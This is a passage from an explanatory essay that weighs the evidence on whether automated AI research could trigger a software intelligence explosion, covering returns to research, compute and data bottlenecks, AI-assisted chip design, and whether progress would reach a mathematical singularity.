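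The estimates for AI itself are lower. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill studied three subfields of AI research in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), with central estimates from 1.2 to 1.9. For language models, Tadepalli gives their estimate as 1.89, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.07 to 3.21. For computer vision it is 1.26, with an interval from 0.73 to 2.09, and the interval for the third subfield is 0.38 to 2.71. Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1, but language models are the most relevant of the three to the systems that might automate research.

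Eth and Davidson collected earlier estimates of *r* by Epoch AI, which range from 0.8 for chess programs to 3.5 for programs that solve a standard kind of logic problem. They think such figures miss some of the progress, because most cover only the efficiency of training. Developers have also made models more useful after training and given them abilities that earlier models lacked. Eth and Davidson suggest that counting each of these improvements could raise *r* by up to a factor of two, and their best guess is 1 to 4.

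They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because in a software intelligence explosion the company would have no new chips to help its researchers. The adjusted range falls almost evenly on either side of the threshold. They still consider an explosion at least decently likely, but their numbers only weakly support that.

### From acceleration to explosion

Even if *r* is above 1, the acceleration could be too slow to fit years of progress into months. Chan and colleagues calculate how long the acceleration would take using the averages from Ho and Whitfill's three subfields, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. These give an *r* of about 1.39 and a difference λ − β of 0.39. Each doubling of software quality therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the last.

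The calculation starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone take to double the efficiency of training. The growth rate becomes ten times higher after about 8.5 doublings. Chan and colleagues add up nine, to be on the safe side:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

At that point, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

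The 17-month result is fragile because how quickly progress accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β. Historical data provide much more information about the ratio of λ to β, which determines whether progress accelerates. A λ of 1.40 is also hard to believe, because any value above 1 implies no penalty for duplicated work.

The table varies λ, with β adjusted to match, and keeps *r* and the first doubling time the same. The first row is Chan and colleagues' example, and the other rows extend their method.

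| λ | β | Time until progress is ten times faster | Improvement in software by then |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 17 months | 370-fold |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 23 months | 3,900-fold |
| 0.50 | 0.36 | 44 months | 15 million-fold |
| 0.30 | 0.22 | 72 months | 900 billion-fold |

All four rows have the same *r*, but their outcomes differ. At λ = 0.5, progress would be only about 1.5 times faster after 17 months, instead of ten times. The software would have to become 15 million times better on the same chips before the pace rose tenfold, and progress might well hit a limit before then.

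The starting pace matters just as much. Chan and colleagues' example begins at today's rate of software progress, but a company that had just automated its research would have millions of new researchers, so it could start faster. Every time in the table is proportional to the length of the first doubling. If that doubling took one month instead of 4.5, the pace would rise tenfold in about 4 months at λ = 1.40 and in about 10 months at λ = 0.5. Eth and Davidson roughly estimate a doubling time of a month or two just after full automation.

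An *r* below 1 rules out lasting acceleration, but software could still improve a great deal in the first year if progress starts fast enough. In one of Forethought's examples, *r* is only 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. Each doubling then takes 35 per cent longer than the last, so the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would still become about 30 times better in a little under a year. Eth and Davidson think this may be roughly how fast the best AI systems improve today with the help of new chips and more spending.

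### Why the estimates of *r* could be wrong

The most serious doubt about *r*, as with λ, is that some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from the growing supply of chips. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which brings large gains when developers train with a lot of compute but fairly small gains when they train with little. Researchers might have got much less out of the transformer if the supply of chips had stayed fixed.

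Eth and Davidson add that each increase in compute may have given researchers a new set of easy improvements, because nobody had tried to design algorithms for models of that size before. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers would stop getting these new sets.

Even a moderate error could change the answer. If a third of the software progress in the data came from extra compute, each estimate of *r* would fall by a third. The estimate for computer vision would drop from 1.26 to 0.84, below the threshold, while the one for language models would drop from 1.89 to 1.26 and stay above it.

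Other errors would push the estimates in the opposite direction. Most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the first stage of training, such as better ways for a model to use tools. They also measure research labour by the number of researchers, which may undervalue capability. If no number of mediocre researchers can replace one brilliant researcher, then turning mediocre AI researchers into brilliant ones adds more labour than the equation allows for.

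Some problems could bias *r* either way. Ho and Whitfill measure research labour by counting the people who published papers in a field. This leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose ideas proved useful, so *r* will be wrong if those fields grew at a different rate. Existing estimates also measure how efficiently developers can train a model, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently it can use one. Nobody knows whether *r* is similar for the two.

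Economists have tested equations like this one mostly on industries that grow by a few per cent a year. Chan and colleagues warn that the equations may not hold at the much higher growth rates of an intelligence explosion.

The doubt about compute seems the most damaging of these, because none of the data come from a period when the supply of chips stayed fixed.

### What if people still do some of the research?

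Everything so far has assumed that AI can do all of the research, but the feedback loop would start to matter before then. In his October 2026 paper, Tadepalli asks whether progress could keep accelerating while people still have to do some of the tasks. He models AI research as a large number of tasks, where extra work on one only partly makes up for too little on another. He assumes that the number of people and the number of chips for running AI researchers stay fixed.

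In this model, better *capability* increases the share of tasks that AI can do, and better *efficiency* increases how much work it gets done on those tasks with each unit of compute. Lasting acceleration needs both to improve quickly enough, and neither can make up for the other.

Suppose only efficiency improves. AI can do half of the tasks, and it becomes so cheap that the company has practically unlimited AI labour for them. All the human researchers can move to the other half, but their number now limits the whole project. The size of the limit depends on σ, which measures how easily work on one task can replace work on another. With Tadepalli's baseline value of 0.61, the most research the company could ever do, relative to what its people could do alone, is:

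(1 ÷ 0.5)^(1 ÷ (1 − 0.61)) ≈ 6 times

If AI could do 90 per cent of the tasks, the ceiling would be about 370 times, but cheaper AI could not raise it.

Now suppose only capability improves. The company has 1,000 human researchers, and its chips can do the work of another 1,000. If AI learns to do every task but needs just as much compute to run, the chips still supply only 1,000 researchers' worth of work, spread over more tasks, so the total can't exceed 2,000. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth because they are the only thing in his model that adds to the number of AI researchers. Without them, the workforce stays fixed while the problems get harder, so research slows down.

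He measures each kind of progress by its returns. Efficiency returns are the number of times AI efficiency doubles when total research to date doubles. Capability returns are the number of times the human ceiling doubles for the same increase in research. Both must be above 1 for progress to keep accelerating, and in the long run the lower one determines how much it accelerates.

For efficiency, he estimates that AI gets about 2.5 times as much done per unit of compute each year, while the number of research staff at the leading companies grows about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the logarithms of these two growth factors is 0.92 ÷ 0.86, or 1.07. His main evidence for the 2.5 figure is that the compute a model needs to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science fell about 3.2-fold a year, not counting better hardware. He combines this with three estimates of training efficiency.

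Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon instead. He assumes that an AI system can do every task shorter than its horizon and none longer, and that METR's test tasks are typical of research work in length. Under these assumptions, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that still needs people. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46 per cent of its growth to better software and the rest to more compute.

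To see how much the uncertainty in these inputs matters, he ran 200,000 simulations, each with a different combination of plausible values.

| | Baseline estimate | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

Progress keeps accelerating in 49 per cent of the simulations, which draw their inputs from ranges wide enough to cover the published evidence. Tadepalli warns that this share is not the probability of an intelligence explosion.

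Efficiency progress is the largest source of uncertainty in the simulations. In 37 per cent of them, capability improves fast enough but efficiency doesn't, while the reverse happens in only 7 per cent. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24 per cent for all the other inputs together. Progress accelerates for good in 85 per cent of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency progress, and in none of the slowest fifth.

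The capability figure may be less secure than it looks, because it treats long tasks as the hard ones. A senior researcher might need only an afternoon to decide which project should get most of the company's compute, but AI might be unable to make that decision well for years. If the last tasks left to humans are short ones that need good judgement, a rising time horizon would overstate how quickly AI is taking them over.

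The efficiency figure is close enough to 1 that ordinary measurement error could move it to the other side. Tadepalli allows for research staff growing between about 1.9-fold and 3.2-fold a year. The efficiency returns would be 1.44 at the low end of that range and 0.80 at the high end. The growth rates also cover different periods, since the staff figures start in late 2022 and the main efficiency figure starts in April 2024.

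Passing the test by a small margin would also mean very little acceleration. With returns of 1.07, each doubling of all the research done so far would eventually raise the pace of progress by only about 5 per cent, so a tenfold increase in pace would take nearly 50 doublings. Tadepalli calls any lasting acceleration of this kind an intelligence explosion, but at his baseline estimate this acceleration would not compress years of progress into months.

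His model leaves out two factors. The need for compute to run experiments might make acceleration harder, and any special benefit from AI with better research taste than the best human might make it easier. The model also can't describe full automation, because people always keep some share of the tasks in it. Full automation would remove the capability condition but not the efficiency condition, which is essentially the same test as whether *r* is above 1.

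### Is the feedback strong enough today?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress has already become self-sustaining. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. Their test multiplies three quantities, and progress accelerates on its own if the product is above 1:

- the return to research, or how much faster algorithms improve than research inputs grow
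- the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the index
- the number of points that a given improvement in algorithms adds to the index

They set the first at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The third is about 6.5 points for every 2.7-fold improvement in algorithms, or about 4.5 points for a doubling. They infer it from how much a model's score rises with extra training compute, assuming that better algorithms and more compute have the same effect.

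The second quantity, the gain in research productivity from each point, has to be at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 per cent. A doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points, so if each point makes research 15 per cent more productive, research effort nearly doubles. With a return of 1, that is about enough to produce the next doubling in the same amount of time. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15 per cent more productive.

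The actual gain per point is probably lower than 15 per cent. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when researchers had no firm evidence that AI made engineers faster. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points averages about 9 per cent a point. To average 15 per cent, the total gain would need to be more than ninefold.

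Both numbers are imprecise. The fourfold gain is the engineers' own estimate, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. If the true gain were twofold, each point would add only about 4 per cent. Human labour is also only part of what goes into research, so total research effort has probably risen by less. The survey comes from Anthropic's report on a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so 16 points may be the wrong distance to use.

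The threshold could also be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues list another estimate in which algorithms of all kinds improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. If that is right and research inputs still triple, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent estimate. But research inputs may be growing faster than they used to, which would lower the return to research and raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

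So the calculation gives only a mild reason to think that AI progress isn't yet self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues expect the feedback to keep getting stronger, because each point of capability seems to help research more than it once did. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, neither of which could do much research. They also cite a comparison in which Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for the Claude models of 2025.

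If the feedback is strengthening, a two-year average could hide that the latest models have already passed the threshold. Suppose the first 8 of those 16 points made engineers only 1.2 times as productive. To reach the fourfold total, the last 8 would then have multiplied their productivity by another 3.3, or about 16 per cent a point. Nobody has measured how much each new model adds to research, so the available data can't show whether this has happened.

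Crossing the threshold once wouldn't guarantee that progress kept accelerating, because AI may be able to improve only some parts of model-building. Suppose half the compute in a training run goes to a process that AI can improve and half to one that it can't. Making the first process twice as efficient cuts the total compute by a quarter. Making it a hundred times as efficient cuts the total by just under half, and no further improvement to it can cut the total by more than half. Progress might speed up sharply while AI improved the first process, then stall until it learned to improve the second.

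## Could a shortage of computing power or data stop the acceleration?

Most estimates of *r* count researchers but not the chips they use. In a software intelligence explosion, millions of AI researchers would have to run their experiments on their company's existing chips. If they could learn much more from each experiment than human researchers do, progress might keep accelerating. If not, most of them would spend their time waiting for chips to become available.

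Economists call two inputs *substitutes* if more of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and *complements* if it mostly can't. Left and right shoes are perfect complements, because a hundred left shoes and one right shoe make only one pair.

The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, puts a number on this. Suppose researchers' wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute. A company that wants to do the same research as cheaply as possible will then use σ per cent more compute per researcher. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. (Tadepalli's model uses the same measure for research tasks.) A standard formula for research effort is:

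effort = (½ × *K*^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ × *L*^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here *K* is research compute and *L* is research labour, and both start at 1. At σ = 1 the formula becomes the square root of *K* × *L*. The table shows the pace of research when labour grows but compute doesn't, assuming no parallel penalty.

| σ | 100 times the researchers | 10,000 times the researchers | Unlimited researchers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
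| 2 | 30 times | 2,550 times | No limit |
| 1 | 10 times | 100 times | No limit |
| 0.83 | 6 times | 15 times | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |

Forethought's research note *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this bottleneck one of the strongest objections to a software intelligence explosion. In one of its examples, which matches the 0.83 row, an unlimited supply of godlike AI researchers makes software progress only about 30 times faster. That would still fit a year of progress into about 12 days. A σ below 1 therefore limits how much extra researchers can speed up progress, but it doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion.

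### What AI companies' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out how σ affects the feedback loop. If σ is above 1, progress keeps accelerating whenever *r* is above 1, as before. If σ is below 1, progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. They consider this fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then cause an explosion without AI.

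When σ is exactly 1, *r* must be multiplied by labour's share of research spending. Ho and Whitfill put that share at about a third, which would bring all their estimates of *r* below 1.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 company-years of data on what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek spent on staff and chips between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period. If companies responded by using far more compute per employee, that suggests compute can replace labour. On this reading of the data, σ is 2.58, so the two are strong substitutes.

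Whitfill and Wu then tried a version that measures compute by the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models. This gives a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, researchers and large experiments are perfect complements, so a million extra researchers would add nothing unless the company could also run more large experiments.

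The results differ because the largest models grew faster than compute got cheaper. Suppose the price of compute falls to a tenth while the largest model comes to need a thousand times as much of it. An experiment at that scale now costs 100 times more. If the company keeps running as many of these experiments per employee as before, it looks very responsive to price when we count raw compute, because it buys far more per employee as the price falls. When we count large experiments instead, it seems to need them at any price, since it runs just as many per employee despite the higher cost.

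Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had almost no data on research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments, so the data could hardly have shown companies replacing those experiments with staff. They acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong. The estimate for raw compute depends heavily on how they calculated compute prices. A different method lowered σ from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold, although they describe the result as qualitatively similar.

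Better data on spending would help, but the choice between the two versions depends mainly on whether useful AI experiments have to grow along with the largest models.

### Do ideas have to be tested at full size?

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) found evidence that many gains from better algorithms appear only at large scale. An earlier study had estimated that algorithms for training language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without the best-known improvements from that period. Most improvements cut the compute needed by less than half, and all the tested improvements combined made training only about 8 times more efficient.

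Much of the difference seems to come from the transformer. An older design, the LSTM, needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extending this trend to the compute typical of a notable 2023 model gives a factor of 352. Developers gained another factor of 3.7 at that scale by training models on more data relative to their size. Together, these two changes account for more than 10 of the nearly 12 doublings in efficiency that Gundlach and colleagues could explain.

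If this is right, much of the apparent progress from new ideas came from a few ideas that became more valuable as companies bought more chips. With a fixed stock of chips, those gains would stop growing. A new idea as important as the transformer would also be hard to recognise, because in a small test it might look like a minor improvement or even a step backwards. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

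The study's main weakness is that its experiments were small. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters, and the biggest LSTM runs used roughly 100,000 times less compute than the runs whose efficiency the study estimates. Epoch AI calls this extrapolation heroic. The study also leaves out improvements made after pretraining, such as step-by-step reasoning.

One could even use its results to argue that small experiments are enough. The transformer's growing advantage was already visible in models that are tiny by today's standards, so researchers might be able to spot such an advantage without a full-size run if they measure how it changes with model size. Whitfill and Wu note that if tests at a thousandth of full size were reliable, a company could run a thousand of them for the price of one full-size experiment. The limit would remain, but AI researchers could keep pushing it back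 if they kept getting better at predicting large-scale results from small tests.

In 2020, for example, researchers used small runs to work out how much data a model of a given size needs, and they got it wrong. Another group published a better rule in 2022. Later studies traced the error partly to the small size of the models and partly to details of the researchers' setup and counting methods. More careful researchers might have caught the setup and counting mistakes without using any more compute, but they probably wouldn't have caught the error caused by using small models.

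Anson Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI essay, thinks a software intelligence explosion is less likely than he did before he looked into the question, though he doesn't rule it out. He has also raised his estimate of software progress to around tenfold a year, which on its own makes an explosion more likely.

### The experiments nobody has run

Ho and Whitfill propose to measure the bottleneck by randomly assigning researchers different compute budgets and comparing how much progress they make. If researchers with a tenth of the compute found nearly as many improvements, a shortage of chips would be much less likely to stop the acceleration. They also want to test whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones, and to find out how much software progress comes from better data.

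They warn that the tests may be impractical. Checking whether an idea works at the largest scale takes as much compute as one of the largest training runs, and few organisations have that much. A randomised test would also have to run long enough to separate the effect of compute from luck, because big improvements are rare.

Gundlach and colleagues have run a small version of the scaling test, but nobody appears to have published the randomised test. Whitfill and Wu said in 2025 that they planned randomised trials, and Ho's later essay still lists the effect of limited compute on researchers as something to study. In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues asked AI companies to publish how they divide their research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI systems. The companies could answer much of this from their own records.

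### Where would the data come from?

Even with enough chips, AI systems could run short of good data. Cunningham and colleagues cite researchers who expect this to hold back progress, but they also cite a study suggesting that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data.

Developers can also have AI write the data. In *distillation*, a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97 per cent of the larger model's abilities but took 3 per cent as much compute to train. But the 3 per cent doesn't include the compute used to train the larger model, and copying a model doesn't produce one better than the best that already exists.

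Developers need to be able to tell the best existing model's good answers from its bad ones to get beyond it. In mathematics and coding, models already learn from automatic checks that do this. Ho suggests that better practice environments with checks like these might be enough to cause a software intelligence explosion, although he doesn't know how far they could take it. These environments would get around the compute bottleneck if designing them took more thought than computing power.

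Feedback is much slower where success depends on the physical world. A company can't find out in an afternoon whether a new battery will last ten years. An AI system might therefore become far better than people at AI research, where its developer can produce most of the data, but still lack the practice to surpass people in medicine or engineering. It wouldn't yet be a superintelligence by the definition used here.

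### Lambert's practical brakes

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains language models, doubts that even AI research provides clear enough feedback. In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, a 2025 reply to *AI 2027*, he describes the work as messy, with researchers reading through data, building intuitions and sometimes risking a large training run on a hunch. When he worked on the model Tülu 3, a small set of AI-written examples of following instructions unexpectedly improved its mathematics and reasoning. He considers this a lucky find that no simple measure of progress would have led to.

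An automated researcher would probably work towards whatever it could measure, such as benchmark scores. Lambert points out that AI companies already pay for training data that looks almost identical to popular tests, so rising scores can exaggerate how much a model has improved. He also expects rising scaling costs to make each further improvement more expensive, and progress in robotics to remain slow.

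Lambert also thinks competition for chips inside each company would slow the acceleration. Customers need the chips too, and most of the research compute goes to improvements that are fairly sure to work. Only 16,000 of Meta's 400,000 chips trained its Llama 3 model. Lambert thinks companies are unlikely to give AI researchers unrestricted use of billions of dollars' worth of compute.

A reader's comment on Interconnects replies that *AI 2027* gets its largest speed-ups from AI that is better than people at all of AI research, including the messy parts. This is a fair answer to the claim that messiness limits the speed of research, but it assumes that AI will learn those parts, which Lambert doubts.

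Later events have weakened some of his case. He saw no sign in 2025 that language models would become far better than people in a narrow field, but the mathematical results of 2026 look a lot like that. His argument about free rein also seems weaker now that AI coding uses a much larger share of OpenAI's research compute. Companies will probably give AI researchers more chips if they use them well. His point about measurement has held up better, since the best evidence of research taste in AI still comes from tasks whose answers people can check.

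### What if AI also improves the chips?

The analysis so far assumes a fixed stock of chips, but AI could also help design and build more of them. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes three feedback loops and roughly estimates how likely each would be, on its own, to keep AI progress accelerating.

| Loop | What AI does | Main delay | Chance of acceleration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
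| Software | Improves algorithms and data | About 3 months to train a new model | About 50% |
| Chip technology | Designs better chips | Many months to adapt factories and make the chips | About 65% |
| Chip production | Builds and runs chip factories, using robots | Years to build a factory | About 80% |

The loops with the longest delays are also the most likely to keep accelerating. Each doubling of hardware research has historically produced roughly five doublings in the computing power a dollar buys, a much better return than most estimates for software. The return on researchers' effort alone would be lower, because hardware research also uses a lot of equipment. In the production loop, twice as many robots can build roughly twice as many factories and robots. Forethought estimates that all three loops together have about a 90 per cent chance of producing acceleration, leaving aside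 obstacles such as regulation and war.

If compute and researchers are complements, a shortage of chips would more likely delay the acceleration than prevent it. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a software explosion improves efficiency about 1,000-fold and then slows down, with slower hardware-driven growth later. Forethought expects AI to automate chip research after software research, because much chip expertise passes from one specialist to another inside companies that don't build AI, and many experiments have to take place in the physical world.

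The chip-technology loop has already started in a small way. *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models* (18 November 2026) reports that OpenAI's models improved parts of AMD's next flagship graphics chip by up to 14 per cent on a combined measure of power, performance and area. The models rewrote the code that describes the circuits and used standard design software to check that each circuit still did the same thing. OpenAI says this amounted to roughly a year of progress in less than five months, which would be at least 2.4 times the usual speed. AMD has sent some of the changes for manufacturing.

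The 14 per cent applies to individual blocks of circuitry. As Hardwareluxx's *KI optimiert KI-Chips* points out, it doesn't mean that the whole chip has 14 per cent more computing power. Even if it did, the gain would equal only about 40 days of growth in the world's supply of AI chips, which is growing 3.3-fold a year. OpenAI also has a financial interest in AMD's success, because a 2025 deal lets it earn AMD shares, depending partly on AMD's share price.

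OpenAI's chip, Jalapeño, gives a better idea of how long the loop takes. OpenAI says its models reduced the area of two of the chip's main units by about 13 and 10 per cent. The design was ready for manufacturing after nine months, instead of the usual 18 to 24, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor*. AI may explain only part of the speedup, because OpenAI's partner Broadcom reuses circuits from its earlier chips.

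OpenAI's models started helping to design its Jalapeño chip in early 2025, but the company expected to have only a limited number of Jalapeño systems running by the end of 2026, and more in 2027. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reports that the chip isn't designed for training. It could let OpenAI run many more AI researchers, but if they lack compute for large training experiments, the chip would do little to relieve that shortage directly.

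## Would the acceleration reach a singularity or fade out?

In Chan and colleagues' example, AI progress becomes ten times faster in 17 months, because each doubling of software quality takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If that pattern continued forever, the infinitely many remaining doublings would take less than two more months in total, and the software would become infinitely good about 19 months after the start. That is a singularity in the strict sense, and Ord has worked out what kind of feedback loop could produce one.

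### Why some equations reach infinity

The usual equations for AI that improves AI come down to this form:

dA/dt = k × A^p

Here *A* is the AI's ability, k is a constant, and the exponent *p* measures how strongly ability feeds back into progress. The earlier growth equation is the case where *p* = 1 + λ − β, so *p* is above 1 exactly when *r* is. Suppose *A* starts at 1 and initially grows at a continuous rate of 100 per cent a year.

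If *p* is 1, the growth rate is constant. *A* reaches 2.7 after one year and about 22,000 after ten, but it remains finite on every date. If *p* is 2, the growth rate doubles whenever *A* doubles. *A* reaches 2 after 6 months, 10 after 10.8 months, 100 after 11.9 months and infinity after 12 months. *A* reaches infinity in finite time for any *p* above 1, although this takes ten years if *p* is 1.1.

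To find out whether some other equation reaches infinity, Ord adds up the time that each small gain takes. If ability improves at a rate f(*A*), a tiny gain dA takes a time of dA ÷ f(*A*), so the whole climb from the starting level *A*₀ takes:

t* = ∫ dA ÷ f(*A*), from *A*₀ to infinity

There is a singularity if this total is finite. If f(*A*) = *A*² and *A* starts at 1, the total is 1. If f(*A*) = *A*, every doubling takes the same time and there are infinitely many doublings, so the total is infinite.

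The function *A* × log *A* falls between these two. Its growth rate is log *A*, which keeps rising, so *A* eventually overtakes every exponential. But the growth rate rises too slowly for *A* to reach infinity in a finite time. If *A* starts at 10, it reaches about 500 after one year, 25 million after two and 10^20 after three. Ord suggests that AI might grow like this if *A* is the number of AI researchers and each of them benefits slightly from having more colleagues. He admits that the case is narrow, since a little duplicated work would prevent this growth.

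A rising growth rate doesn't prove that a singularity is approaching. If ability grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next, 30 per cent in the one after, and so on, it would be about 300 times higher after a year but still finite at every later date.

### How long is one trip around the loop?

These equations also assume that better AI starts to improve its successor immediately. In practice, developers have to design, train and test the successor before it can help. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and this delay makes a singularity much harder to reach.

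If every generation takes 6 months, ten years contain 20 generations. The first might multiply ability by ten, the second by a hundred and the third by a thousand, but ability would still be finite after 20 finite gains. However large those gains are, reaching infinity requires infinitely many generations.

If the generations instead take 12 months, 6 months, 3 months and so on, infinitely many of them fit into 24 months. Ability would then grow without limit in that time even if each generation added the same fixed amount. But the tenth generation would have about 17 hours to produce its successor, and the twentieth would have one minute.

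Generation times can keep shrinking forever without producing a singularity. Suppose each generation takes 12 months divided by its number in the sequence, giving 12, 6, 4, 3 and 2.4 months, and so on. A hundred generations would take more than five years, a million would take more than 14 years, and infinitely many would never fit into a finite time. The first two generations are the same length as in the halving series, and the third is only a month longer, so nobody could tell from the first few generations of a real AI system which series it was following. Ord similarly argues that a measured *r* above 1 is some evidence of an explosion, but that the eventual outcome depends on the whole future path.

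Generation time is easy to confuse with doubling time, which earlier sections used. Suppose each generation takes 6 months, and successive generations multiply ability by 2, then 4, then 16. The generation time stays constant, but the doubling time falls from 6 months to 3 and then to 1.5, which looks like the run-up to a singularity.

### Infinity on which scale?

The choice of scale matters less here than it did for Chalmers's argument. It can determine whether progress seems to accelerate, as it does for chess programs. But it doesn't determine whether progress is heading for a singularity, at least when one scale is the logarithm of the other, because if a quantity reaches infinity on a certain date, so does its logarithm.

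But some scales reach infinity without anything remarkable happening. A system that gets 90 per cent of its tasks right fails once in 10 tasks on average, one that gets 99.9 per cent right fails once in 1,000, and a perfectly reliable one never fails. The average number of tasks between failures would therefore become infinite even though reliability only rose from 99.9 to 100 per cent. Ord warns that METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like this. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task METR tests, but the system might still learn slowly or lack creativity.

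### How short could a generation get?

The training run is usually the longest step in building today's AI systems, and until recently developers were making it longer. Epoch AI found that the training time of leading language models grew about 1.4-fold a year from 2020.

Training runs are worth extending only up to a point. Epoch AI's *The longest training run* explains that a company that starts later can use better hardware and algorithms, so a very long run may produce a worse model than a shorter one that started later. If progress makes training more productive at a continuous rate of *g* a year, the best length is 1 ÷ *g* years. With algorithms improving 3-fold a year and the computing power a dollar buys improving 1.35-fold, *g* is about 1.4 and the best length is 8.6 months.

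The same formula implies that training runs would get shorter during an intelligence explosion. If algorithms improved ten times as fast on a fixed stock of chips, the best length would be about a month. This gives companies a reason to shorten their runs, but the formula doesn't predict how good the resulting models would be.

Physics also sets a minimum, because training involves long chains of calculations that extra chips can't shorten. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024) derives the shortest possible run for a standard kind of model:

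80 × *N* × *L* × *t* ÷ *b*

*N* is the number of parameters, *L* the number of layers, *t* the time one matrix multiplication takes and *b* the number of tokens the model processes between updates to its weights. The 80 is the product of at least four multiplications per layer in each step and 20 tokens of training data per parameter. For example, with a trillion parameters, 100 layers, 10 microseconds per multiplication and 10 million tokens between updates, the minimum would be about two hours.

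That minimum is far below the three months that a large run can take today, so this limit alone wouldn't stop a burst of very fast progress. But it assumes unlimited chips, and a fixed stock would hold a company back much sooner. The minimum also rises as models grow. With ten times the parameters and twice the layers, it would be almost two days, unless developers could also process more tokens at a time.

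Tests are harder to speed up, because developers can only learn whether a new system can finish a long research project by letting it try one. Any improvement that needs new hardware takes even longer. Ord's examples of feedback loops range from seconds, for changes to a model's scaffold (the software around the model that gives it tools and instructions), to decades, for developing a replacement for the machines that print today's most advanced chips.

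### Can AI avoid the wait?

Improving a model after its main training avoids the wait for a new training run, but Ord points out that such quick loops cover only a small part of what makes AI better at research. He expects that a system repeatedly redesigning its own scaffold would improve somewhat and then stop, because the model inside stays the same.

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that using some efficiency gains to shorten training runs would make progress accelerate about 20 per cent more slowly. On its central estimate, software has to double five times before the pace of progress doubles. If training time also has to halve, software has to double a sixth time.

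Training runs slow the acceleration more if full automation arrives suddenly, while the runs are still long. Forethought modelled this case with software that initially doubles about once a month, and calculated how long the software would take to reach infinity in the model.

| Doublings of software needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run lasts 30 days | First run lasts 100 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
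| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Retraining makes the process two to three-and-a-half times longer. Forethought concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish within 10 months unless training runs have become shorter beforehand or improvements after training are large. Forethought assumes in both of its calculations that training runs can keep getting shorter for as long as necessary, an assumption Ord rejects.

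A floor on generation time would prevent a singularity. Suppose each generation doubles AI's ability, and generation times fall from 12 months to 6, 3 and 1.5 but can't go any lower. At month 24, when ability would have become infinite without the floor, five generations have passed and ability is 32 times its starting level. It then grows 256-fold every year. Ord finds a similar path plausible, in which growth speeds up while generation times fall, continues as a very fast exponential once they reach the floor, and levels off when the improvements run out.

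A singularity in the strict sense is therefore very unlikely. This is less reassuring than it sounds because, as Ord points out, AI research running at a constant ten times the human pace would still bring a decade of progress every year.

### Forethought's estimate of the burst

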